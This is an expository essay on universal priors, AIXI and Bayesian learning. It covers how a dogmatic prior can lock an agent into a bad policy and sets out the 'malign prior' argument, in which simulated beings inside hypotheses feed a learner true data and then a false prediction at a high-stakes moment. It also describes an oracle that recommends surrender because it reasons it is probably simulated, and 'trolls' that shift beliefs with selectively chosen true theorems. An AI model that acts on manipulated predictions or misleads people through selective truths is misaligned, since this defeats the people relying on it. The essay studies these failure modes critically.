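A translator of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, can multiply or divide the weight of a hypothesis by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives a bound of 2²⁰⁰⁰ for the change if we also rescale the weights to add up to one. Prediction still works because each error removes at least half of the remaining probability, so a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ adds at most 1,000 errors. A learner that will make a billion predictions can ignore the extra errors, but one that will make only 1,000 has no guarantee.

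A designer can exploit this freedom by modifying a machine so that any program beginning with 1 prints the designer's favourite sequence, and any program beginning with 0 runs the rest of its code as before. The favourite sequence then has a prior probability of at least 1/2, however complicated it is, although translating a program from the old machine adds only one bit. If the sequence is wrong, the first contradictory bit rules it out, so the designer gains very little. For an agent, a false hypothesis can last much longer, because the agent may never see the evidence against it.

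### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior with decision theory to define AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that give probabilities for observations and rewards depending on the agent's actions. Averaging them gives the mixture

ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(observations and rewards | actions)

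where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for environment ν. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, treats AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. The report describes this prior as "not an arbitrary choice" because it has a mathematical motivation in the theory of algorithms. But AIXI is optimal by definition under whatever prior it uses, so its optimality cannot be a reason for choosing one.

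The definition also leaves open what AIXI should expect from programs that stop printing. Because of these programs, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than one. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that total ignorance about what comes next is an equally natural interpretation, and define expected utilities for that case. Two agents with the same universal prior could therefore choose different actions because their designers interpreted the missing probability differently.

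The guarantee for prediction does not carry over to action. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so every error lowers the weight of the hypotheses that caused it, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike explains that AIXI learns the value of its own policy but generally does not learn the value of actions it never tries. In the earlier bandit example, the agent abandoned its best option for the same reason, but only after seeing some unlucky payoffs. AIXI can avoid the best option from the start because of its prior alone.

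### The indifference prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs two reference machines that make AIXI perform badly. The first applies to an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1.

Each program on the new machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step of the agent's life. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All 2ᵐ patterns of swaps are equally long, so they have equal weight. For every program that rewards action 1 at a given step, another program of the same length rewards action 0 instead. AIXI therefore assigns every policy the same value, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

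Experience does not help AIXI, because under this prior each swap is independent of the earlier ones. If action 1 is rewarded at the first step, AIXI learns something about the first swap but nothing about the second. The prior that gave every pattern of black and white ravens the same probability had the same problem.

This machine is quite artificial. It has no programs shorter than m bits, and the designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance, because the result would no longer hold if the agent lived longer than planned. Running ordinary programs on the new machine requires a translator of m bits, so for a lifetime of 1,000 steps the universal prior would not have guaranteed good prediction either.

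### The dogmatic prior

The second construction needs only a very short translator. A designer chooses any computable policy π, however bad, and a small number ε, here 0.01. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays zero reward forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ = 0.5ν + 0.005ξ

This still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior. Dividing the weights by their total of 0.505 gives ν a probability of 0.990 and ξ a probability of 0.0099.

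ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so observations leave their probabilities at 0.990 and 0.0099. The agent never tests the threat and therefore never gets evidence against it.

If the agent deviates from π, it gets nothing with probability 0.990 and at most 1 with probability 0.0099, so the value of deviating is at most 0.0099. The value of following π is the same under ν and ξ. If that value is above 0.01, AIXI follows π.

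For example, suppose the agent can press either of two buttons, and π is the policy of always pressing the left one. The left button gives a reward of 0.02 and the right one gives 1. AIXI will press the left button forever, provided it always expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It would consider the right button only if it expected so little from the left one that it had little to lose by switching.

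With ε = 0.01, the translator needed to run ordinary programs on the new machine is only 7 bits long. A predictor using the new machine makes at most 7 more errors, but AIXI can lose nearly all the available reward. Leike and Hutter show that in a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

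Other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if somebody can freely choose the weights of their hypotheses. One exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead and considers only environments in which it can always get back to any situation. Punishment cannot be permanent in these environments, so the agent's prior cannot include a threat of permanent punishment.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

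Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by the reward it achieves across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. A policy's score is its value under ξ, and AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the test use the same reference machine.

Leike and Hutter show that a different machine can reverse the ranking. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button. We can write an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is to press left and 1 forever otherwise, and choose a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.99. AIXI scores at most 0.01 on the new test, and every agent that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. There is also a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

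One can also keep the test fixed and change AIXI's own machine. With a dogmatic prior for a very bad policy, AIXI's score falls almost to the minimum. A company that chose the reference machine for such a test could therefore decide which agent won.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy does. Suppose a rival does better than some policy in one environment. The class of all computable environments also contains one that leads both policies to the point where they first act differently, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 at every step and the rival 0. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't rule out the original policy's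 Pareto optimality.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Genewein and colleagues still describe AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence, but they accept that this choice may matter in practice "beyond a theoretical nuisance".

### Looking for a natural machine

One reply is that nobody would choose these machines in good faith, so we should require a natural one, but "natural" is hard to define. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to give each universal machine a natural weight. He considered how likely each machine is to simulate each of the others, with shorter translators making a simulation more likely, and hoped that repeating this process would lead to stable probabilities he could use as the weights. Leike and Hutter report that no stable probabilities exist.

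One could also accept only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because one of its translators is as long as the agent's life. It also excludes dogmatic priors for complicated policies, because translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy. But the policy "always press the left button" is very short, so both translators for its dogmatic prior can be short. A rule strict enough to exclude a 7-bit translator would exclude nearly every alternative to the standard machine, and somebody would still have to choose the standard.

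Genewein and colleagues suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. That may work better than searching for the natural machine, but it requires choosing the data instead.

### Adding exploration

A bad prior can last because the agent never tests it, so the obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added periods of exploration, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013. Its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives a stronger guarantee for Inq, which has a limited planning horizon and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq's shortfall itself goes to zero, not just its average.

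Thompson sampling also works. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the discounted reward, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in 100 would be an ordinary environment, and the best policy for that environment may well break the designer's rule. The agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment to which the prior gives some weight, though there is no guarantee of how fast.

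*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends such guarantees to an agent that has no model of its environment. The agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that would follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and acts at random in a fixed fraction of steps. With suitable settings, its shortfall eventually stays below any level chosen in advance. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on the agent's own behaviour. Kim and Lee can satisfy this condition only with an idealised device called a reflective oracle. AIXI cannot match the guarantee because no deterministic agent can keep its shortfall below every level under 1/4 in all computable environments.

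These guarantees hold for every universal prior, but they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap it cannot escape therefore counts as optimal if it does as well as possible within the trap. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A regret guarantee for Thompson sampling also requires assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

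*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible to it. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. The result covers every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time.

An agent that explores enough to guarantee it will discover that an invented punishment is false must also be willing to trigger a real one, because the evidence for the two is exactly the same until the agent deviates. To treat them differently, the agent needs a prior that distinguishes them, and the universal prior does so only by the length of their programs.

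### Convergence or computability

Another well-known problem is that the universal prior cannot be computed. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike proves that even a computation that runs forever and keeps revising its answer cannot produce AIXI's exact policy, though it can produce a nearly optimal one.

Defenders usually answer the objections to the choice of machine and to uncomputability separately, but their answers conflict. They say the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run because all universal priors almost surely converge to the same predictions. They also say uncomputability hardly matters because we can approximate the prior, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. However, computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

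The reason is an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable learner, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit that the learner gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the learner is, but the learner never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

If the learner forecasts coin tosses with Jeffreys's prior, and we choose 0 whenever it gives the two bits equal probability, the argument produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. The pattern is obvious, but the learner never detects it. A more sophisticated computable learner would detect it but would fail on some more complicated sequence.

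Two approximations can therefore have different blind spots, for example because they started from different reference machines. If one learner gives some probability to a sequence that the other rules out, the usual convergence theorem no longer applies. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that the first learner must then give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same data. We could require all approximations to have the same blind spots, but that would mean assuming more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such extra assumptions.

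An artificial agent can act only on what it computes, so it has to use an approximation of the universal prior, and the choice of reference machine may affect it forever. A defender might say that the uncomputable prior is the agent's real belief and the approximation is only a way of calculating it, but that is hard to accept when the agent can't act on that prior.

Li and Teng show that an approximation that is good on average can also fail badly in particular environments. Suppose a predictor's average code length is within 0.001 bits of the ideal, and the prior gives one environment a weight of one in a million. In that environment, the exact learner's total squared prediction error is at most of the order of 20, but the approximate learner's can be of the order of 1,000. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the approximation adds less than 0.001. This average is reassuring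 only if the prior gives enough weight to the environments the learner will actually meet.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

The best-known attempt to build a working version of AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the class of all programs with trees that predict the next bit from a limited number of previous bits. Each tree sorts the past into contexts. Within each context, it predicts the next bit using Jeffreys's prior for a coin, which gives a 1 a probability of (s + 1/2)/(n + 1) after s 1s in n bits. The prior over trees gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Context tree weighting averages over all the trees without listing them, and the agent plans by simulating many futures at random.

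These trees can learn the alternating sequence that the simpler learner could not. A tree that uses only the previous bit keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. After ten 0s, each followed by a 1, it assigns a probability of 0.955 to a 1 after the next 0. But no tree can learn a pattern that depends on bits further back than its limit, so the designer determines what the agent can learn by choosing the limit and how to turn observations into bits.

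The agent learned to play simple games, including noughts and crosses, a small form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. This showed that a computer could run an agent with AIXI's structure, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI also cannot represent itself or an environment that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable hypotheses and AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with universes, which are programs that describe the agent together with everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that several such agents can predict one another consistently.

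A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter program than one containing two unrelated agents, because the program can describe their common parts once. The prior therefore leads an agent to expect others to behave as it does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it can cooperate where a player following standard game theory would defect.

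The choice of reference machine makes little difference when an agent faces an exact copy of itself, but it could matter a great deal when the other agent is merely similar, because the machine determines how much shorter a joint description of the two is than separate descriptions. Two designers who chose different machines could therefore build agents that disagree, before meeting anyone, about whom they can expect to cooperate.

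## Whether hypotheses inside the universal prior could steer an agent

A dogmatic prior requires a designer who picks the reference machine to get a particular result. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior may be "malign" even if its designer is honest, because beings in the universes that some of its programs simulate might steer its predictions. The argument has no obvious logical flaw, but it depends on differences in program length that nobody knows how to estimate. The debate has taken place in blog posts and comments, without experiments, and several people who take the problem seriously doubt that it matters in practice.

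### Christiano's argument

Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The universal prior weights a program by its length and ignores how long it takes to run. A very short program can therefore have a large weight even if it simulates an entire universe.
2. Some simple universes eventually contain intelligent beings with goals, who spread and gain control of their surroundings.
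3. These beings discover that their laws of physics are simple. They conclude that a program simulating their universe has a noticeable weight in the universal prior, so their actions affect what the prior predicts.
4. They work out who might be using the prior, on which reference machine, and for which decisions.
5. A program that simulates a universe has to read its output from somewhere in it. The beings find the places that a short program would be likely to read, and write there the data that a user of the prior is about to observe. The program then predicts the data correctly and keeps its weight.
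6. When the user faces an important decision, the beings write a false prediction that leads the user to do what they want.

For example, if the user were deciding which computer program to run next, the beings might get the user to run one that recreates them in the user's universe.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In the most favourable programming language, the rules take 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for an instruction such as "read this cell at regular intervals", for a total of 16 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess, based on a 10-cell pattern that can grow forever and a 12-cell pattern that can copy itself in a related game, though neither is close to intelligent. Xu's final estimate is between 10 and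 1,000 bytes.

### Counting the bits

A short program is not enough, because an honest program might be shorter. Suppose a learner predicts the data from a camera. An honest program has to describe our universe and say where in it the camera is:

honest length = our universe + pointer to the camera

A manipulated program describes another universe and a place to read the output. Its inhabitants also have to choose this camera's data to imitate. If they do so with probability q, the effect on the weight is the same as adding log₂(1/q) bits to the program:

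effective manipulated length = other universe + place to read + log₂(1/q)

The pointer to the camera could be long. Specifying one cubic millimetre of the observable universe by its coordinates takes about 300 bits, and specifying one second of its history takes about 60 more. The beings can instead find the camera by asking which data people feed into universal predictors before important decisions. If there are 2²⁰⁰ such sequences and the beings choose among them at random, the choice takes only 200 bits.

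Suppose each universe takes 500 bits to describe and the place to read takes 50. The honest program is then 860 bits long and the manipulated program is effectively 750, so the latter has 2¹¹⁰ times the weight. If the place to read took 250 bits, the honest program would have 2⁹⁰ times the weight. Both programs predict the camera's data correctly until the beings intervene, so observations before then leave the ratio unchanged, as they did with the dogmatic prior.

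These lengths are only illustrative, since the real ones are unknown. Xu's range for the manipulated universe alone spans almost 8,000 bits, while a difference of 100 bits in either direction practically decides the matter. One reviewer of Xu's post complained that both the argument and the standard objections to it omit the necessary count of universes with such beings, and of users of the prior, among programs of a given length.

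Xu estimates how much the beings gain by being selective. They can ignore everyone whose reference machine makes the beings' universe complicated, which might leave between one user in a million and one in a billion. If only one decision in a thousand is important, they can ignore the others too. Being selective in both ways multiplies their weight on the remaining decisions by between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. An honest program could try to do the same by describing our universe and then searching it for data that someone is feeding into a universal predictor. But it would need code to define "universal predictor" and "important decision", which intelligent beings can work out for themselves.

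Xu suggests reducing this advantage by using very precise historical data to choose the reference machine. The beings would then have to simulate our history in detail to know which machine we will use. That could take more computing power than they can spare, though perhaps not if their universe has far more of it than ours.

### Getting a message out

Beings inside a hypothesis may not be able to control any place that a short program would read, because the simplest instruction is to start reading at the beginning of time, long before any life exists. Xu reports Christiano's reply that programs whose predictions aren't manipulated have the same difficulty, since a program that predicts a camera's data must also skip the billions of years before the camera exists. Specifying a starting time makes both kinds of program longer, though some very large numbers have short descriptions.

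The beings also can't see the program's output, but they don't need to know whether it will turn a given signal into a 0 or a 1. If a program reads their signal the wrong way round, its output doesn't match the learner's data and it drops out. The beings can write the same message in many places and many codes, and only the programs that read it correctly will keep their weight. Each additional code they have to allow for lowers the share of programs that work, and this reduction should be counted in the bits needed to specify where to read.

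### The limit on prediction errors

The universal prior's prediction errors are bounded. In his review of Xu's post, John Wentworth concluded from this that manipulators cannot have lasting influence in any computable world, and that enough data would remove the problem.

But manipulators can choose when the errors happen. Each false prediction that misleads the learner eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so manipulated programs that start with 2¹¹⁰ times the weight of the honest one can mislead the learner at most 110 times. If the manipulators predict correctly until an important decision arrives, earlier data doesn't reduce this number, and a single false prediction may be enough to steer the agent.

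Christiano replied to Wentworth that the danger comes from important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback. If the beings can recognise these decisions, they can give false predictions about them without losing any weight. He agreed that the problem is unimportant if feedback arrives on every important decision and there is time to recover from a mistake. The argument therefore matters much less for a learner that forecasts tomorrow's weather and can check the result each day than for one that chooses between two irreversible plans and never sees the result of the plan it rejected.

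Wentworth accepted the emphasis on feedback but thought designers could give it in advance. If they knew the right answers, they could train the learner on examples of every kind of decision that a manipulator might recognise. Christiano pointed out that they would also have to find the relevant examples before the learner met a catastrophic one.

### A change of behaviour that no line of code describes

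A program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then switches to manipulated predictions needs an extra instruction for when to switch. Even so, it may not be longer than an honest program.

Xu replies that the manipulated program contains only laws of physics, a starting state and a place to read, and that the beings decide for themselves when to lie. The objection works against programs with an explicit switch, such as the one in the previous section that printed ten 0s and then only 1s, but not against programs that simulate intelligent life. The beings' decision still adds bits to q. If only one civilisation in a thousand would try to influence the prior, it adds 10 bits.

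Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), adds that the manipulators' opportunities to intervene eventually become rare, because they must intervene at moments that are fairly easy to describe, and there are only so many short descriptions. A learner that passes many such moments without interference should conclude that none is coming. But Wyeth expects the learner to reach this conclusion slowly, so the fear of interference could affect its decisions for many years.

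### Simulating a prior that nobody can compute

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so the beings, who live in a computable universe, cannot calculate its predictions or simulate anyone who uses it. They therefore seem unable to find out which decisions depend on it.

They could instead simulate people who use a computable approximation. But anyone who wants answers in a reasonable time will choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to predict one camera is extremely slow. On this view, the beings have little influence on practical approximations, even though they can reason about them. They can influence the exact prior, but cannot reason about it well enough to use that influence.

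Simulation also leads to a loop. The beings would be simulating a universe that contains a predictor, which runs a program containing the beings. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because the simulation also has to include irrelevant galaxies. By the time their simulation reached the output they wanted to control, the program might already have read that output in their distant past.

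One commenter answered that the beings can reason without simulating. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of reliability the government looks for without simulating it. Chess programs likewise play well with only a rough model of what their opponent expects them to do. But nostalgebraist replied that small errors sometimes change the character of a problem. For example, the layer of air that clings to a wing is very thin, but calculations that leave it out get the forces on the wing wrong. A loop in which every level approximates the one below might be such a problem.

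The participants then discussed whether reflective oracles could make such a loop consistent. One suspected that beings who could foresee the effect of their message, and react to it, could send only random noise. Another thought that real information could get through. They agreed that they would need a formal model to settle the question, and neither had one. This leaves a gap in the step where the beings work out who uses the prior, but it doesn't show that the step is impossible.

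### Rival manipulators

If many civilisations try to push the same decision in different directions, their efforts might cancel out. Knowing this, they might not try.

Xu doubts that the cancellation would be exact. A universe that is 10 bits simpler than its nearest rival has about 1,000 times the weight, so a single universe may dominate. Civilisations with different goals would also care about different decisions. Even if 100 universes were equally simple, their civilisations could take turns, each acting in a random 1% of cases.

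Even if the manipulated programs cancelled each other out, the learner's predictions would not match those of an honest program. Suppose an honest program gives an event a probability of 99% but has only 1% of the total weight. If the manipulated programs split the rest equally between "yes" and "no", the learner's forecast will be about 50%, because the honest program has too little weight to move it much.

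A better reason for hope is that manipulation might not be worthwhile. If sensible people everywhere realise that the prior is malign, they will not use it for important decisions, and there will be nobody to manipulate. In the discussion of his post, nostalgebraist made the related point that if civilisations are all trying to work out which universe they are in, the would-be manipulators are also potential victims, and everyone would be better off if nobody manipulated. Both ideas assume that civilisations in different universes reason alike, and they fail if some universes contain powerful but naive users of the prior.

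### The same problem without the universal prior

David Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument does not depend on the universal prior. He imagines that humanity has built an honest and extremely intelligent oracle and is deciding whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. Humanity asks the oracle which choice the president will approve of in ten years' time.

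By ordinary reasoning, humanity should fight. But the oracle reasons that simulating one oracle at a crucial moment takes little computation, so there may be millions of simulations for every real case. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence real oracles, and that the simulators' values probably resemble the aliens' more than humanity's. If it recommends war, the simulators will presumably show it a disappointed president, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrender. In the real universe, humanity follows its advice and loses territory.

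The oracle predicts its own future observations as well as it can, and no program inside it has to simulate a universe. Matolcsi thinks its main fault is that it reports probabilities without considering how much depends on each possibility. If there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, but the real oracle's decision affects a billion times as many resources as each simulated one's, the real case should have 1,000 times as much influence on the choice as all the simulated cases together. The oracle's probabilities also differ from those of the people it advises. A farmer on the border can object that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle, but the oracle can reply that he may not exist beyond the few words it has heard from him.

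Matolcsi uses the universal prior only for an infinite universe, where simple counting doesn't work. Under this prior, one simulation in an easily described place can get more weight than many elsewhere. Running a large number of simulations is also less useful to the manipulators, because picking out one of a trillion identical copies takes about 40 extra bits, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion.

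Weighting cases by importance is a promising remedy, but it requires knowing in advance which parts of the universe matter, as Jessica Taylor notes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017). If the measure of importance were wrong, manipulators could exploit the error, for example by giving their simulated decision-makers control of a region that the measure overrates. A commenter adds that a machine that learns what matters by observing a human teacher is no safer, because manipulators can also distort its predictions about the teacher.

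### A predictor that leaves itself out

Wyeth was initially sceptical. He thought that if the best available reasoning implies that we are probably in a simulation, we should take that seriously, and that it would not be a mistake in the prior. Conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University later convinced him that there is a mistake.

The universal prior does not assume that the learner is part of the world it predicts. Under this prior, the data could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine. The manipulated program does not need bits for much of this information, because beings who want to influence decisions will simulate only places with decision-makers. People would not find it surprising that their data come from a thinking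 observer, because they already know that anyone who reasons about the world is somewhere in it.

Wyeth compares the learner to someone who believes minds are separate from matter. Such a person might be astonished to be a conscious being rather than a rock, and conclude that a conscious creator had arranged it.

In another review of Xu's post, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy gave a similar diagnosis, but she expects the problem to threaten any sufficiently powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and treats itself as outside the world. If she is right, replacing the universal prior with another would not be enough. Her own theory removes the rules that connect a world to a particular observer's data, which takes away the manipulators' largest advantage. Wentworth also expects the problem to disappear once learners can represent themselves properly. Christiano thinks such changes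 remove one advantage but not the whole problem.

Taylor's post gives a reason to side with Christiano here. Suppose a learner knows that it is a physical machine, but not which of the machines receiving its data it is. Aliens could build real planets that resemble Earth, which she calls zoos, and place many such machines on them. Most machines with the learner's data might then be in zoos, so the learner would expect to see whatever the aliens had arranged.

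Wyeth still doubts that the universal prior is malign in practice. The manipulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants also have to care about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can barely reason about. Even then, he does not expect them to start with a large advantage over programs that predict without manipulation.

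### Learners that a computer can run

A computable learner can exclude simulated universes by limiting running time. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposes giving equal probability to all programs up to a certain length and stopping each after a fixed number of steps. This learner has an error bound like that of the universal prior, at least compared with honest programs that are fast enough to finish. Another commenter objects that the search might still find a program that is itself a capable learner with its own goals. The error bound would not prevent such a program from waiting for a good moment to lie.

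A gentler method is the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. If the penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, a simulation that takes 2²⁰⁰ steps loses 200 bits. In the earlier example, if the honest program were fast, this would turn the manipulated program's advantage of 110 bits into a disadvantage of 90. But Taylor doubts that this is enough, because a program can reason about what manipulators would do without simulating their universe, and such a program could be both short and fast.

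The version of the argument that could apply to a real machine is therefore closer to Matolcsi's than to the original. It requires a learner, or a program inside the learner, that can reason about simulations and estimate what the simulators want. The machine must also act on the resulting predictions without considering the stakes, in cases where no feedback will correct it. Matolcsi thinks this probably won't matter in the near future, because there are more ordinary reasons not to trust an oracle with such decisions.

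Christiano also considers the problem "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". A learner is vulnerable mainly when some of its hypotheses are much more intelligent than the learner as a whole, and he regards this as a poor use of computing power. Taylor reports Christiano's view that a neural network is probably safe if it has to set separate parameters for every step of its computation, because a short description then cannot produce a long calculation. Many networks reuse parameters, so this argument does not cover them.

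## True evidence selected to mislead

An informant can mislead a learner without lying, by choosing which facts to pass on. If the facts are the results of coin tosses, the learner can correct for this by modelling how the informant chooses. If they are mathematical theorems, this is much harder. When a computable learner simply conditions on every theorem it is shown, someone who shows it only true theorems can push its belief in an undecided sentence up or down as far as they like. In 2018, the researcher Sam Eisenstat constructed a prior that limits this, but it is based on the assumption that the evidence arrives at random.

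### Reporting only the heads

Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the learner considers both equally likely. Somebody tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses this example to show that the right conclusion depends on how the informant chose what to report:

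| Informant's method | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picks three tosses at random before seeing the results | 0.89 |
| Reports three of the heads whenever there are at least three | 0.59 |
| Reports every head and no tails | 0.06 |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the informant chose which tosses to report before seeing the results, three heads give odds of 8 to 1. If the informant reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against. A learner that wrongly assumes the first method is 89% sure that the coin favours heads when it probably doesn't, even though every report was true.

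More evidence makes the mistake worse. If the coin lands heads a third of the time, an informant who reports only heads will report about 333 of 1,000 tosses. A learner that uses Jeffreys's prior and treats these reports as a random sample will put the chance of another head at 99.85%. If it knows the informant's method and counts the unreported tosses as tails, it will put the chance at 33%.

To correct for selective reporting, the learner must condition on the informant having made the report, not just on the reported fact. This requires a prior over the informant's methods. If the learner gives equal probability to the first and last methods in the table, it should put the probability that the coin favours heads at 0.51. A different list of methods would give a different answer, and a default prior for the coin doesn't specify which methods to include.

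### When the bare fact is enough

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern examine when a learner can skip this step. It can condition on the reported fact alone if the informant was equally likely to report that fact in every case where it is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. An informant who chooses in advance which tosses to report satisfies it, but one who reports every head does not, because they would have said something else if the first toss had also been a head.

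The condition often fails even in simple cases. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), an informant sees the roll of a die and announces either that it is at most 4 or that it is at least 3. If the learner conditions on the announced fact alone, its probability for a three or a four rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever statement it hears, so it could predict the rise, as Judy Benjamin could. If the informant chooses at random when both statements are true, the probability should stay at 1/3. No method of choosing makes conditioning on the announced fact alone correct for both statements. *Robust Probability Updating* therefore proposes other rules for a learner that does not know how the informant chooses.

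A learner cannot tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof that any pattern of reports is compatible with the condition, but they add that compatibility sometimes requires the learner to rule out cases it had thought possible.

### Uncertainty about theorems

A learner can easily work out what each hypothesis about the coin implies, but it cannot do this for mathematics in general. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent learner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum, without doing any calculation.

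A computer can calculate that digit, but no program can settle every mathematical question. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves some sentences and refutes others. No program that always halts can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. A learner with computable probabilities therefore cannot give every provable sentence a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. It can obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but its beliefs will always have consequences it has not recognised.

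### Halving the odds with a true theorem

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Abram Demski showed how an informant, whom he calls a troll, can exploit those unrecognised consequences. He credits the simplest version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant. That version covers any computable learner that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", gives every theorem nonzero probability, and conditions on each theorem it is shown. Let x be a sentence the learner is unsure about.

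1. There must be a theorem t for which P(t | x) is at most 1/2. Otherwise the learner's probabilities given x would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, and a program could use them to tell the two apart.
2. The troll finds such a t but does not announce it. Instead it announces "if x, then t". This is also a theorem, because t is provable whether or not x is true.
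3. The announcement rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false, but none of the cases in which x is false. The new odds for x are

P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t | x) × P(x) / P(not x)

which is at most half the old odds. A learner that started at 1/2 will be at 1/3 or lower after one announcement and below 0.1% after ten. To raise the probability again, the troll announces theorems of the form "if x is false, then t". The learner still meets the assumptions of the proof after every update, so the troll can continue until somebody proves or refutes x. If nobody can, the troll can continue forever.

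Each update looks reasonable by itself. For example, the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. Someone who learns this may well trust the axiom less. The trick works because the troll leaves out the proof of t. If the learner had considered x and t independent, also learning t would return x to its original probability.

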